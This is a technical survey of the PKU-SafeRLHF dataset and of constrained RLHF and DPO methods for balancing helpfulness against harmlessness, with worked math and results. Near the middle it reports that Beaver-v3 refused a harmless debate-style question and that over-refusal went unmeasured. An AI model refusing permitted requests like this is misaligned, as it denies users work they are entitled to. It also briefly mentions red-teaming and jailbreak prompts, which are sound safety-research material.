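# PKU-SafeRLHF as a testbed for constrained and multi-objective preference optimization

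## The dataset, its labels and the ideas behind the methods

PKU-SafeRLHF is a public dataset of questions and chatbot answers, released by a research group at Peking University. Each entry has one question and two answers. Annotators ranked the two answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and marked each answer as safe or unsafe. Most of the questions ask for something harmful, such as how to bribe an official or break into a government database. Researchers use the dataset to train language models and compare training methods, aiming for a model that is as useful as possible without helping anyone do damage.

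Developers usually turn a raw language model into an assistant through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and developers train the assistant to score well with that second model. One ranking per pair is enough as long as people know what "better" means. This is unclear for a question about making a bomb, because a complete and accurate answer is the most useful one to the person asking and the worst one for everybody else. A dual preference therefore ranks the same pair twice, once by how useful the answers are and once by how harmful they are. Whoever trains the model decides how much each ranking should count.

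### How the Peking University group built it

*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) describes how the full release was built. The team tuned three base models from Meta's Llama family, with 7, 8 and 70 billion parameters, on Alpaca, a Stanford set of 52,000 instructions with model answers. The largest, Alpaca3-70B, wrote 63.6% of the questions, and WizardLM-30B-Uncensored, a model whose developer had stripped out refusals, wrote another 14.0%. For each category of harm, the team wrote safety guidelines and picked 30 example questions. They then told the model to produce three new questions that broke the guidelines, in rising order of severity. The model also added a motive or some background to existing questions, so that a bare request for a poison became a complaint about an employer followed by the request.

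Three smaller models wrote the answers: the original Alpaca-7B, Alpaca2-7B and Alpaca3-8B. Ji and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1.5, which makes a model's word choices unusually random. For each first answer, they drew ten candidates for the second, kept the three least similar to the first, threw out garbled text and picked one of the rest at random. The two answers in a pair therefore differ more than two ordinary samples from one model would, which makes them easier to rank. The team deliberately used small models with no safety training. They avoided finished chat models so that other researchers could see everything that had gone into the starting point, and they kept to 7 and 8 billion parameters because a single machine with eight large GPUs can train a model of that size.

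Twenty-eight full-time annotators labelled the data with help from GPT-4. They first checked each question and answer against 19 categories of harm, from insults and copyright infringement to human trafficking. An answer is labelled safe only if it poses no risk in any of the 19. The label covers the exchange as a whole, so a refusal of a dangerous request counts as safe. Unsafe answers also get a severity level. Minor harm can be put right without outside help, moderate harm requires the authorities or professionals, and severe harm affects whole groups and takes national or international resources to repair. In the version of the paper published at the ACL conference, Ji and colleagues report that 72.5% of the unsafe answers are moderate, 13.5% minor and 14% severe.

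GPT-4 proposed labels with a written analysis, and the annotators used both to refine their judgements. GPT-4 also did the first round of quality control, checking 20% of each batch and sending the batch back if less than 80% of that sample passed. Human inspectors and then the researchers checked samples of the remaining data.

The harm categories reflect political judgments. Under "endangering national security", Ji and colleagues list private discussion of "reactionary" topics as a minor harm and undermining the government's credibility as a moderate one. They class a medium-sized protest without a permit as a moderate harm to public order. Few such questions may come up in practice, but a model that scores as harmless on this dataset meets a standard that annotators in Beijing applied. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that sensitivity to harm differs between regions and that the dataset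 is almost entirely in English.

### Versions and counts

The name PKU-SafeRLHF covers several collections, and results on one do not automatically carry over to another.

*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the oldest related dataset, which has safety labels for 333,963 answers, as well as 361,903 ranked pairs. It uses 14 harm categories, compared with 19 in PKU-SafeRLHF. The same group then collected new pairs in three rounds for Safe RLHF, the first training method built around the two rankings. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports about 95,000 pairs in total, again with 14 categories. In the first round, 1,448 of 5,318 prompts had nothing to do with safety, whereas models wrote at least 77.6% of the prompts in the later PKU-SafeRLHF release specifically to provoke harm.

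Many papers on training methods use smaller subsets called PKU-SafeRLHF-10K and PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, which contain about 10,000 and 30,000 pairs. Both predate the 2024 release.

| Collection | Labelled answers | Ranked pairs | Harm categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails (2023) | 333,963 | 361,903 | 14 |
| Safe RLHF, three rounds (2023) | – | about 95,000 | 14 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, full release (2024) | 265,000 | about 83,000, each with two rankings | 19 |

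The last row needs an explanation because Ji and colleagues advertise 166.8k preferences. PKU-Alignment's *PKU-SafeRLHF* collection page on Hugging Face lists 44.6k prompts and 265k labelled answers, which matches the paper. PKU-Alignment earlier listed the main set of pairs at 83.4k rows, exactly half of 166.8k, so the advertised figure almost certainly counts the helpfulness and harmlessness rankings of each pair as two preferences. The page now shows 164k rows for the main set, which may well be another double count rather than new annotation. A separate file holds 81.1k pairs with a single overall ranking. A researcher who trains on "the full release" therefore has roughly 83,000 distinct pairs, a little under two per prompt.

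### When the two rankings disagree

Dai and colleagues illustrate the conflict with a user who asks for help in becoming a serial killer. Answer A declines, saying it gives no advice on illegal activity. Answer B starts by explaining that becoming one takes careful planning, patience and a strong mental state. Annotators are expected to rank B above A for helpfulness, because it does what the user asked and is better structured, but A above B for harmlessness. A gets the safe label and B the unsafe one. A training method that uses only the helpfulness ranking will learn from this pair to help users who want to commit murder.

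The annotation handbook deliberately excludes safety from its definition of helpfulness, which puts accuracy first, followed by useful information, conciseness and following the instructions. A refusal that gives a reason and adds safety advice counts as more helpful than a bare "Sorry, I can't help you".

Some pairs differ from the serial-killer example. In one that Ji and colleagues print, the user wants to bribe an official without leaving evidence, and the answer that warns about the law and recommends an attorney wins both rankings. In another, the user wants to steal classified files and both answers recommend targeted phishing emails. Annotators judged one answer more helpful and the other more harmless, but labelled both unsafe at the severe level. Judged by the harmlessness ranking alone, the winner would look like a good example to copy, but the safety label shows that it is not.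 Pairs with two unsafe answers were common in the early data. They made up 13,687 of about 31,300 pairs in the first Safe RLHF round, compared with 4,837 pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer.

Annotators also seem to answer more consistently when they judge helpfulness and safety separately. Dai and colleagues had the answers from their first round annotated both ways. Annotators agreed with one another 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, but only 61.65% on a single overall ranking. In spot checks, the researchers' approval rate was at least 90% for the separate judgments and below 80% for the single ranking. Even the higher agreement rates are modest, since two people choosing at random would agree on half of all pairs.

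Those figures describe the 2023 annotation, which a different pool of 70 workers carried out. For the 2024 release, Ji and colleagues report that annotators agreed with the researchers 83.8% of the time and with GPT-4 82.3% of the time. These rates appear much higher than in 2023, though some of the agreement may be deference, because the annotators had seen GPT-4's suggestions. The labels are also less certain for minor harms. A classifier that Ji and colleagues trained on them distinguished safe from unsafe with 93% accuracy but identified only 47% of the minor harms as minor.

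It is less clear whether separate rankings produce better models. When Ji and colleagues trained Alpaca2-7B on the dual rankings, it beat the starting model on harmlessness in 94.0% of comparisons, against 88.6% after training on the single ranking. For the original Alpaca-7B, the figures were almost equal, at 86.5% and 86.1%. The researchers used Safe RLHF for the dual rankings and ordinary RLHF for the single ranking, so the differences cannot be attributed to the labels alone.

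### The reward model and the cost model

Most methods first turn the rankings into scores. The standard tool is the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. It assumes that every answer y to a prompt x has a hidden score R(x, y), and that the chance of people preferring answer a to answer b depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(a beats b) = exp R(x, a) / [exp R(x, a) + exp R(x, b)] = σ(R(x, a) − R(x, b))

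Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which rises from 0 to 1 as z increases. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73, and a gap of 2 gives 0.88.

A reward model is a language model with its last layer replaced so that it outputs one number. Dai and colleagues train it on the helpfulness rankings by making the observed choices as probable as possible. With a as the more helpful answer, they minimize

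reward loss = −E[log σ(R(x, a) − R(x, b))]

where E is the average over the dataset.

The cost model C learns from the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels together. Let h be the more harmful answer of a pair and k the less harmful one, and let s equal +1 for an answer labelled unsafe and −1 for one labelled safe. Then

cost loss = −E[log σ(C(x, h) − C(x, k))] − E[log σ(s(h)·C(x, h)) + log σ(s(k)·C(x, k))]

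The first part is the Bradley-Terry loss again, with harm in place of helpfulness. The second part lowers the loss when the model gives unsafe answers a positive cost and safe answers a negative one. In the dataset paper, Ji and colleagues print this loss without the first part, though they describe adding the label terms to the ranking loss. Later papers plot harmlessness as the cost with its sign reversed.

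The extra terms in the cost model's loss give zero a meaning. The reward loss depends only on differences, so rewards of 3 and 1 for two answers fit the data exactly as well as 103 and 101. The shift can even vary from prompt to prompt. A reward of zero therefore has no particular meaning, and no one can tell from the reward alone whether an answer is helpful enough. Two models can still be compared on the same prompts, because the shift cancels. Shifting the costs, however, changes the cost model's loss. Suppose the model gives an unsafe answer a cost of 2, so the label term contributes a loss of 0.13. Subtracting 5 from every cost leaves the ranking part unchanged, but the same answer now has a cost of −3 and its label term contributes a loss of 3.05.

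Dai and colleagues also interpret the loss by imagining an answer exactly on the border between safe and unsafe, with its cost fixed at zero. Each safety label then amounts to one more comparison, between the real answer and the imaginary one, so the Bradley-Terry formula covers both parts of the loss. Ji and colleagues provide some outside support for the zero threshold. They asked people to grade answers on a safety scale where 3 or below meant unsafe, and found that a cost of zero fell between grades 3 and 4.

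For evaluation, Dai and colleagues trained a "unified" reward model and cost model on balanced data from all three rounds. On held-out pairs, the reward model picked the answer that annotators had found more helpful 73.95% of the time. The cost model picked the more harmful answer 70.44% of the time, and the sign of its score matched the safety label for 85.83% of answers. The single-round models ranked pairs somewhat more accurately, at 74% to 78%.

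The reward model misranks about one pair in four, and the cost model gives about one answer in seven a score with the wrong sign. Annotators disagree with one another so often that much higher ranking accuracy was hardly possible. Random errors matter less than these rates suggest because they average out over hundreds of prompts, but systematic errors do not. For example, if a scorer overrates long answers, a method that produces long answers will look better than it is, however many prompts the test includes. Different scorers can also rank the same methods in a different order.

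### The KL penalty and DPO

Training a model simply to maximize reward goes wrong, because the model drifts into odd text that happens to score well. The usual remedy is to charge it for moving away from the reference model, the model from which training starts. Write π for the model in training, π₀ for the reference model and β for the size of the charge. The goal is then to maximize

E[R(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

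over answers y that π generates. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)). It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as they part.

This problem has an exact solution. Define

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. A little rearranging turns the goal into β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is never above zero, so the best choice is π = π*. In words, the ideal model keeps the reference model's answers and reweights them, multiplying the probability of each by the exponential of its reward. A small β allows large changes and a big β hardly any.

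In a toy example with three possible answers, a user asks something dangerous, and the reference model is equally likely to give a harmful and detailed answer, a safe and helpful one, or a refusal. Let β equal 1. The safety score is the cost with its sign reversed, so a negative score means harm.

| Answer | Reward | Safety score | Probability at the start | Probability after training on reward alone |
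|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful and detailed | 2 | −2 | 0.333 | 0.665 |
| Safe and helpful | 1 | 1 | 0.333 | 0.245 |
| Refusal | 0 | 1 | 0.333 | 0.090 |

The formula gives the probabilities in the last column. The exponentials of 2, 1 and 0 are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and the formula divides each by their sum, 11.11. Average reward rises from 1 to 1.58, but average safety drops from 0 to about −1, and the harmful answer becomes twice as likely.

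For a real language model nobody can add up Z(x) over every possible text. RLHF gets around this by sampling answers, scoring them and nudging the model, which is slow and often unstable. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, takes a shortcut. Deng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Reward Modeling for Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Model*, give a compact account of the derivation. Solve the formula above for the reward:

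R(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

Now put this into the Bradley-Terry formula. Only the difference between two rewards matters there, and both answers share a prompt, so Z(x) cancels. What remains is a loss that needs no reward model and no sampling. With a as the preferred answer,

DPO loss = −E[log σ(β log(π(a|x)/π₀(a|x)) − β log(π(b|x)/π₀(b|x)))]

In the toy case, training on reward makes the harmful answer 2.72 times as likely as the safe and helpful one. The natural logarithm of that ratio is 1, which is exactly the gap between their rewards. DPO would reach the same three probabilities if it had unlimited comparisons from people whose preferences followed those rewards.

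DPO learns from one ranking per pair of responses, but PKU-SafeRLHF supplies two, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, and they often conflict. The dataset also labels each response as safe or unsafe. Much of the research on it is about how to use all three with DPO.

### Constraints, weights and the Pareto front

One approach treats safety as a limit instead of a goal. Dai and colleagues would ideally maximize reward subject to C(x, y) ≤ 0 for every answer the model might give. Reinforcement learning cannot guarantee that, so they settle for an average:

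maximize E[R(x, y)] subject to E[C(x, y)] + d ≤ 0

where d is a number that the experimenter sets, and a larger d makes the limit stricter. To solve this they fold the limit into the objective with a Lagrange multiplier λ, a weight on cost that rises while the model breaks the limit and falls when it has room to spare.

Requiring safety only on average is much weaker than requiring it of every answer. In the toy case, the reference model has safety scores of −2, 1 and 1 with equal probability, for an average of 0. It meets the constraint with d = 0 but still gives the harmful answer one time in three. A very safe refusal on one prompt can also offset a harmful answer on another.

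The alternative is to treat helpfulness and harmlessness as two goals and let a user or experimenter choose a preference weight for each. Different weights produce different models, and plotting each model's helpfulness against its harmlessness gives a trade-off curve. The Pareto front is the set of points that no other point beats on one goal without doing worse on the other. If we ignore the KL penalty, three models that each always give a different one of the toy answers illustrate this. The model that always refuses has reward 0 and safety 1, and it is off the front because the safe and helpful model is just as safe and has reward 1. The harmful model, with reward 2 and safety −2, is on the front because neither of the others matches its reward. A model can therefore be on the front and still be unfit to release.

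### Why so many groups use it

Direct measures of the dataset's popularity are poor. In the first version of their paper, Ji and colleagues cite 439,870 downloads and more than 1,200 GitHub stars, but the downloads are of BeaverTails and the stars are for the Safe RLHF code. Hugging Face once listed 166,000 for the main PKU-SafeRLHF set and later 6,570, in the column that normally shows recent downloads. Counts that vary this much probably reflect automated jobs more than interested readers. Paper Digest, a service that ranks publications, placed the paper by Ji and colleagues eleventh among the most influential from ACL 2025. Research that uses the dataset is better evidence of its popularity. Groups in China, Japan, South Korea and the United States have tested new training methods on it, and some groups train on it but evaluate on other benchmarks. For example, Deng and colleagues, at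 the Harbin Institute of Technology in Shenzhen, trained all their reward models on PKU-SafeRLHF and then measured safety on three other benchmarks.

PKU-SafeRLHF is one of the few public datasets that rank the same pair of answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness and also label each answer. A method with a constraint needs all of this information. The Peking University group has also released trained reward and cost models under the name Beaver, so a newcomer can score a model without hiring annotators. The data are free for non-commercial use.

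The usual starting model, Alpaca-7B, also helps because it is small enough for a university budget. Dai and colleagues chose it partly because it gives both harmless and harmful answers, in nearly equal numbers on their test prompts. If it already refused everything dangerous, a safety method would have nothing to improve. However, large gains over Alpaca-7B are measured against a model that had no safety training.

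## Safe RLHF and its reinforcement-learning successors

Safe RLHF, the Peking University group's own method for training on two rankings, is the baseline for most later papers on PKU-SafeRLHF. Two successors from 2025 also maximize reward under a limit on average cost, but aim to enforce that limit more reliably.

### From every answer to the average

Dai and colleagues required the average cost of answers to stay at or below −d, rather than limiting the cost of every answer. They set d to 0 in the first round of training and to 3 in the next two. A limit below zero allows for variation in cost between answers. If costs followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3, lowering the average from 0 to −3 would reduce the share of answers with costs above zero from 50% to 16%.

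Write J_R for the average reward and J_C for the average cost plus d, so that a model meets the limit when J_C ≤ 0. Safe RLHF then looks for

min over π, max over λ ≥ 0 of [−J_R + λ·J_C]

If a model exceeds the limit, J_C is positive and increasing λ can make the bracket arbitrarily large, which rules that model out as the minimum. If a model is below the limit, J_C is negative, so the bracket is largest at λ = 0, where it depends only on the reward.

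### How the multiplier moves

Training alternates between two updates. In the first, the chatbot answers a batch of prompts and the reward and cost models score the answers. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that keeps each step small, then shifts the chatbot toward answers with a higher value of

[R(x, y) − λ·C(x, y)] / (1 + λ)

Dividing by 1 + λ makes the weights on reward and cost sum to 1. At λ = 1 they count equally, and at λ = 4 cost has 80% of the weight. Dai and colleagues add the usual KL penalty for leaving the reference model and split it between reward and cost, so that the penalty's weight doesn't depend on λ. They also mix in ordinary training on the Alpaca instructions.

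The second update changes the multiplier:

ln λ(new) = ln λ + α·λ·J_C

Here α is a step size, 0.01 in the first round and 0.04 afterwards, and J_C is estimated with a moving average of recent costs. If λ is 1, α is 0.01 and the limit is 0, an average cost of 2 raises λ to about 1.02. These small increases continue at every step while the average stays above the limit, and each one pushes the next model update further toward low cost. If the average then drops to −3, λ falls by about 3% per step and reward regains influence on the updates.

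λ changes faster when it is large, because it also appears on the right-hand side of the update. With an average cost of 2, a multiplier of 5 rises to 5.53 in one step, while a multiplier of 0.1 rises only to 0.1002. If λ has fallen close to zero while the model was safe, it will therefore increase slowly when the model becomes harmful again.

In the toy case from the previous section, the three answers have costs of 2, −1 and −1. At λ = 1, the ideal model gives the harmful answer 9% of the time and has an average cost of −0.73. That is below a limit of 0, so λ falls to 0.46, where the average cost is 0 and the model gives the harmful answer one time in three. A limit of −0.7 would hold λ at 0.96 and the harmful answer at 10%, but would reduce average reward from 1.15 to 0.86. The method allows as much harm as the limit d permits whenever that raises the reward, so the choice of d matters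 at least as much as the method that enforces it.

### Three rounds from Alpaca-7B to Beaver-v3

Dai and colleagues ran the whole procedure three times and called the resulting models Beaver-v1, v2 and v3. Each round used new answers from the latest model, new human rankings, and new reward and cost models. Before the second and third rounds, the researchers also attacked the model by hand and added prompts that still drew harmful answers. Dai and colleagues report how the data changed:

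| Round | Limit on average cost | Starting λ | Prompts from attacks | Pairs with two unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 13,687 of 31,335 |
| 2 | −3 | 0.5 | 464 | 6,339 of 30,523 |
| 3 | −3 | 1 | 636 | 1,973 of 33,300 |

Human annotators labelled 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's answers to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% of Beaver-v3's. Judges also compared answers from the four models in pairs, and the researchers converted the results into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. With GPT-4 as the judge, Beaver-v3 scored 244.91 points higher than Alpaca-7B on helpfulness and 268.31 points higher on harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, these gaps correspond to winning about 80% and 82% of comparisons. With human judges, the gaps were 363.86 points on helpfulness and 237.98 on harmlessness, which correspond to winning about 89% and 80%.

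These gains are large, and human judges confirm them, but they reflect the whole procedure. The researchers changed the prompts, the data, the scoring models, the limit and several training settings between rounds, so these figures don't show how much the adaptive multiplier contributed. The evaluation set also includes a tenth of the prompts from each round of attacks, and those resemble the attack prompts used in training. GPT-4's two scores also overlap, because when judging harmlessness it was instructed to favor answers that follow the user's instructions and, among safe answers, those with more helpful information.

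One of the published attacks asks the model to explain the advantages of restricting access to education. Beaver-v2 did so, which the researchers counted as a failure, while Beaver-v3 refused on principle. But a student preparing for a debate could ask the same question. The evaluation did not separately measure over-refusal, which means refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one.

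### Seven fixed weights

To find out whether adapting λ helps, Dai and colleagues also trained models with a fixed weight ν, maximizing R − ν·C with ν set to 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. They had GPT-4 compare each model with Alpaca-7B and plotted the win rates for helpfulness against those for harmlessness, producing one of the first trade-off curves in this line of work. The two lowest weights improved helpfulness at the expense of harmlessness, and the three highest did the reverse. Weights of 1 and 2 gave more balanced models, but Safe RLHF did better than either and lay beyond the curve drawn through the fixed-weight results.

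This result is theoretically surprising. In the toy case, a fixed weight of 0.46 gives the same model as the adaptive multiplier under a limit of 0. More generally, for an ideal learner with a KL penalty, every constrained solution is also the best solution for some fixed weight. A fine enough sweep of fixed weights should therefore include the model that Safe RLHF finds.

Several things could explain the gap. The sweep is coarse, with no values between 2 and 5. Training stops long before the ideal solution, so the order in which the model learns helpfulness and safety may matter, and an adaptive weight changes that order. Very large fixed weights also outweigh the KL penalty unless the experimenter rescales the objective, as Safe RLHF does by dividing by 1 + λ. The researchers report no repeat runs, so some of the difference may be chance.

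The comparison supports adapting the weight in practice, since one adaptive run found a better balance than seven runs with guessed fixed weights. A limit on average cost is also easier to interpret than a weight that trades off two arbitrary scores. The experimenter still has to choose d, α and the starting λ, and Dai and colleagues changed all three after the first round. The experiment does not show that an adaptive weight can produce models that no fixed weight could.

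### One overall ranking or two separate ones

Dai and colleagues also trained a model with ordinary RLHF on the single overall ranking of the first-round answers. This improved helpfulness notably, but it improved harmlessness much less than Safe RLHF did. In 2024, Ji and colleagues repeated the comparison with the full PKU-SafeRLHF release and three starting models, and added Safe RLHF on BeaverTails. The table gives the share of comparisons that each trained model won against its starting model, first on helpfulness and then on harmlessness.

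| Starting model | PKU-SafeRLHF, single ranking | PKU-SafeRLHF, two rankings | BeaverTails, two rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | 81.4% / 86.1% | 87.3% / 86.5% | 76.8% / 83.7% |
| Alpaca2-7B | 84.3% / 88.6% | 87.4% / 94.0% | 78.7% / 63.8% |
| Alpaca3-8B | 82.5% / 86.8% | 87.8% / 92.5% | 74.9% / 77.1% |

Two rankings did better than one in all six comparisons, by 3 to 6 points on helpfulness and 0.4 to 6 points on harmlessness, but the training algorithm changed as well as the labels.

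The last column suggests that the data mattered more than both. Safe RLHF with two rankings from BeaverTails did worse than ordinary RLHF with a single ranking from PKU-SafeRLHF in every case. When Ji and colleagues compared the two Safe RLHF models directly, the one trained on PKU-SafeRLHF won 81% to 90% of comparisons on helpfulness and 87% to 92% on harmlessness. The answers in PKU-SafeRLHF come from the same three starting models, which probably helped because the reward and cost models were trained on the kind of text they later scored.

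### A limit that holds with high probability

Safe RLHF uses the costs of recent training samples to check whether a model meets the limit. That estimate can be too low by chance, and the model may do worse on new prompts. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier et al., 2025) addresses this with a method called HC-RLHF, which holds out some prompts, trains on the rest under a deliberately strict limit, and then tests the finished model on the held-out prompts. If the model fails, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" instead of the model.

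During training, the limit τ applies to a pessimistic estimate of the average cost:

average cost + K·(standard deviation of cost) ≤ τ

K grows with the confidence the user demands and shrinks as the number of samples increases. It is the sum of two standard margins of error, one for the training batch multiplied by 4 and one for the held-out set multiplied by 2. The researchers add these multipliers because repeated checks during training make a model look safer than it is. For 90% confidence, a batch of 128 answers and a held-out set of 4,000 prompts, K is about 0.5. If costs have a standard deviation of 4, the model's average cost must then be −2 or lower to satisfy a limit of 0.

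The final test is much easier to pass. It computes

upper bound = average cost + t·(standard deviation)/√m

on m held-out prompts, where t is about 1.28 for 90% confidence. With 4,000 prompts and a standard deviation of 4, the added margin is only 0.08. The algorithm returns the model if the upper bound is within the limit.

The guarantee holds because the algorithm can return a model that breaks the limit only if the upper bound falls below the model's true average cost, and the bound is constructed so that this happens at most 10% of the time. The argument assumes that the sample average follows a normal distribution, which is reasonable for 4,000 prompts. Chittepu and colleagues also offer a version based on Hoeffding's inequality, which replaces that assumption with a known range for the costs. For costs between −20 and 20, it would widen the margin to about 0.68. Both versions assume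 that users will send the same mix of prompts as the held-out set, and the researchers acknowledge that new attacks or changes in phrasing would weaken the guarantee. The proof also counts "No Solution Found" as safe, so a developer who gets that result and falls back on the original model has no guarantee about that model.

Chittepu and colleagues trained three models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, using preference data that they attribute to the BeaverTails paper. In 30 trials with the smallest model, HC-RLHF never returned a model that broke the limit. This narrowly demonstrates the promised failure rate of at most 10%, since 30 successes in a row rule out rates above about 9.5% with 95% confidence. They did not run the same 30 trials with Safe RLHF. In a single trial with Llama3.2-3B, both methods met limits of 0, −4 and −7, but only HC-RLHF met −9 and −12.

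HC-RLHF also did better when GPT-4o-mini compared answers to 100 test prompts. With Llama3.2-3B, it beat Safe RLHF 55 to 30 on helpfulness and 46 to 29 on harmlessness, and the rest were ties. The harmlessness result is close to what chance could produce, and a stricter training limit would be enough to explain it. The helpfulness gain is harder to attribute to the limit, and some of it may come from HC-RLHF's use of a simpler reinforcement-learning algorithm than PPO.

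### A fixed penalty and a different cost model

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, drop the adaptive multiplier. Their method, CS-RLHF, maximizes

J_R − λ·max(J_C, 0)

with λ fixed, where J_C is again the amount by which the average cost exceeds the limit. This differs from the fixed weights that Dai and colleagues tried. A fixed weight keeps rewarding lower cost however safe the model already is, while this penalty disappears once the average is within the limit.

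The researchers prove that the best model under this objective has at least as much reward as the best model within the limit. They also prove that it exceeds the limit by at most ε if λ ≥ R_max/ε, where R_max is the largest possible magnitude of a reward. The best model within the limit incurs no penalty, so a model that breaks the limit scores higher only if its extra reward exceeds its penalty. Extra reward is bounded, so a large λ allows only a small violation. The printed proof works only if rewards are never negative. If they can have either sign, as the theorem allows, the required λ doubles.

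In practice the bound is loose. Pandit and colleagues use a cost between 0 and 1 with a threshold of 0.5, and choose a moderate λ by trial and error. If rewards ranged from −4 to 4, roughly the range that Dai and colleagues plot for their evaluation prompts, a λ of 30 would guarantee only that the average cost stays below about 0.77. The theorem also applies only to a perfectly optimized model, which PPO does not produce. Like Safe RLHF, it limits the average cost rather than the cost of each answer.

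In the toy case, any fixed penalty above 0.46 gives exactly the model that the adaptive multiplier finds under the same limit, so the size of λ should not matter once it is large enough. But it did matter when Pandit and colleagues trained real models. When they set λ to 30, every answer they tested fell within the safe region, but many useful answers lost much of their reward. One likely reason is that a single update made while the average is over the limit can push it far below the limit. When they let λ vary between 3 and 10, many answers to jailbreak prompts, which disguise harmful requests to get past a model's safeguards, remained unsafe.

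The second change is to the cost model, which Pandit and colleagues trained as a classifier on 2,500 answers that people had labelled safe or unsafe, without using rankings. They argue that rankings distort Dai and colleagues' cost model. If annotators rank one safe answer as slightly more harmful than another, the ranking pushes up the first answer's cost, and k answers to a prompt produce k(k − 1)/2 comparisons but only k labels. In their worked example with five answers, the rankings outweigh the labels, and a safe answer ends up with a cost of about +0.1.

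The example does not match Dai and colleagues' published loss, which includes both safety labels every time a pair appears, so the number of label terms grows with the number of comparisons. Using the published loss and keeping the safer answer's cost at −0.9, as in the example, gives the other answer a cost of −0.45 regardless of how many answers there are.

Their measurements are harder to dismiss. On 1,000 answers from the Safe RLHF test data, the older cost model flagged 422 of 466 safe answers as unsafe, while their classifier, retrained on the matching training data, flagged 22. The sign of the older model's score agreed with the label for only 58% of answers, compared with the 86% that Dai and colleagues report. A difference in the data, the model version or the threshold could explain the gap. The case for classifiers is also disputed, since Dai and colleagues had found that using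 a safety classifier's raw score as the cost improved harmlessness much less than their own cost model did.

To separate the two changes, Pandit and colleagues trained all four combinations and had people label the answers to prompts from their own test collection:

| Cost model | Training objective | Safe | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Adaptive multiplier | 64.0% | 59.2% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed penalty | 70.3% | 63.0% |
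| CS-RLHF | Adaptive multiplier | 75.3% | 65.6% |
| CS-RLHF | Fixed penalty | 93.6% | 90.3% |

The new cost model helped more than the new objective, and together they raised safety by almost 30 points, far more than the sum of their separate effects. The settings may have put the third combination at a disadvantage, because a cost between 0 and 1 moves the multiplier much more slowly than costs that range over 10 or 20 units, unless the experimenter also raises α.

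The prompts also favor CS-RLHF, because its cost model was trained on the same collection, which the researchers built around jailbreaks and sensitive wording. In a larger test, human judges compared CS-RLHF with Safe RLHF on 1,172 prompts from that collection. With ties counted as half a win, CS-RLHF won 54% of comparisons on helpfulness and 59% on harmlessness, a much smaller lead than in the table.

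### When the cost model is wrong

Both guarantees apply to the cost model's average score. The harm that people would see equals that score plus any harm the cost model misses, and neither theorem limits the missed harm. Errors on old test data are a poor guide to how much harm is missed, because training pushes the chatbot toward answers that score well, including those whose harm the cost model underestimates.

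HC-RLHF has a more basic problem. Chittepu and colleagues trained its cost model only on harmlessness rankings, without the safety labels that make zero the boundary between safe and unsafe answers. A certificate that the average cost is below zero with 90% confidence therefore does not show that the average answer is safe. A larger held-out set would not help, because it would only give a more precise estimate of the same average score.

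CS-RLHF has a meaningful threshold, but its classifier still makes mistakes. The classifier labeled 898 of 1,000 answers from the CS-RLHF model as safe, but human reviewers judged 56 of those (6%) unsafe. Among the Safe RLHF answers it labeled as safe, 9% were unsafe. A chatbot could therefore satisfy this classifier on every answer and still give harmful answers about 6% of the time.

The same gap affects Pandit and colleagues' per-answer guarantee, which applies after training. The chatbot writes ten answers, and the system picks the one with the highest reward after subtracting a penalty for any cost above the threshold. If at least one candidate's cost is within the threshold and the penalty weight λ is large enough, the chosen answer's cost exceeds the threshold by at most ε. A human expert judged 76 of 80 answers chosen this way safe, compared with 49 of 80 for Safe RLHF. The four failures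 may have come from classifier errors or from prompts for which all ten candidates were unsafe.

A held-out test could account for the cost model's errors if annotators graded the answers. If they read 100 randomly chosen answers and found none harmful, a developer could say with 90% confidence that the true rate of harmful answers, by those annotators' standards, is below 2.3%. The developer would need fresh answers and new labels for each model tested, and the result would apply only to similar prompts.

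## Finding the safety weight: Constrained DPO and one-shot dualization

Safe RLHF and its two successors use reinforcement learning to enforce their limit on average cost, but this isn't strictly necessary. Once λ is fixed, the task is ordinary training on one combined score, R − λ·C, which DPO can do. The difficulty is choosing λ, and two groups proposed ways to do so in 2024. One, at Tulane University, trains a model, measures its cost, corrects λ and trains again. The other, at the University of Pennsylvania, calculates λ before training the final model.

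Both start from the formula for the ideal model under a KL penalty, with the combined score in place of the reward:

π_λ(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp([R(x, y) − λ·C(x, y)]/β) / Z_λ(x)

The three-answer example shows where the multiplier of 0.46, for a limit of 0 on average cost, comes from. With safety scores of −2, 1 and 1, the average is zero when the harmful answer has a probability of one third. With β = 1, the harmful answer has weight e^(2 − 2λ), the safe and helpful one e^(1 + λ) and the refusal e^λ. For the harmful answer to get one third of the total, its weight must be half the sum of the other two:

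e^(2 − 2λ) = ½ · (e^(1 + λ) + e^λ)

Dividing by e^λ and taking logarithms gives 2 − 3λ = 0.62, so λ is about 0.46.

| Answer | Probability at the start | After training on reward alone | With λ = 0.46 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful and detailed | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Safe and helpful | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.49 |
| Refusal | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.18 |

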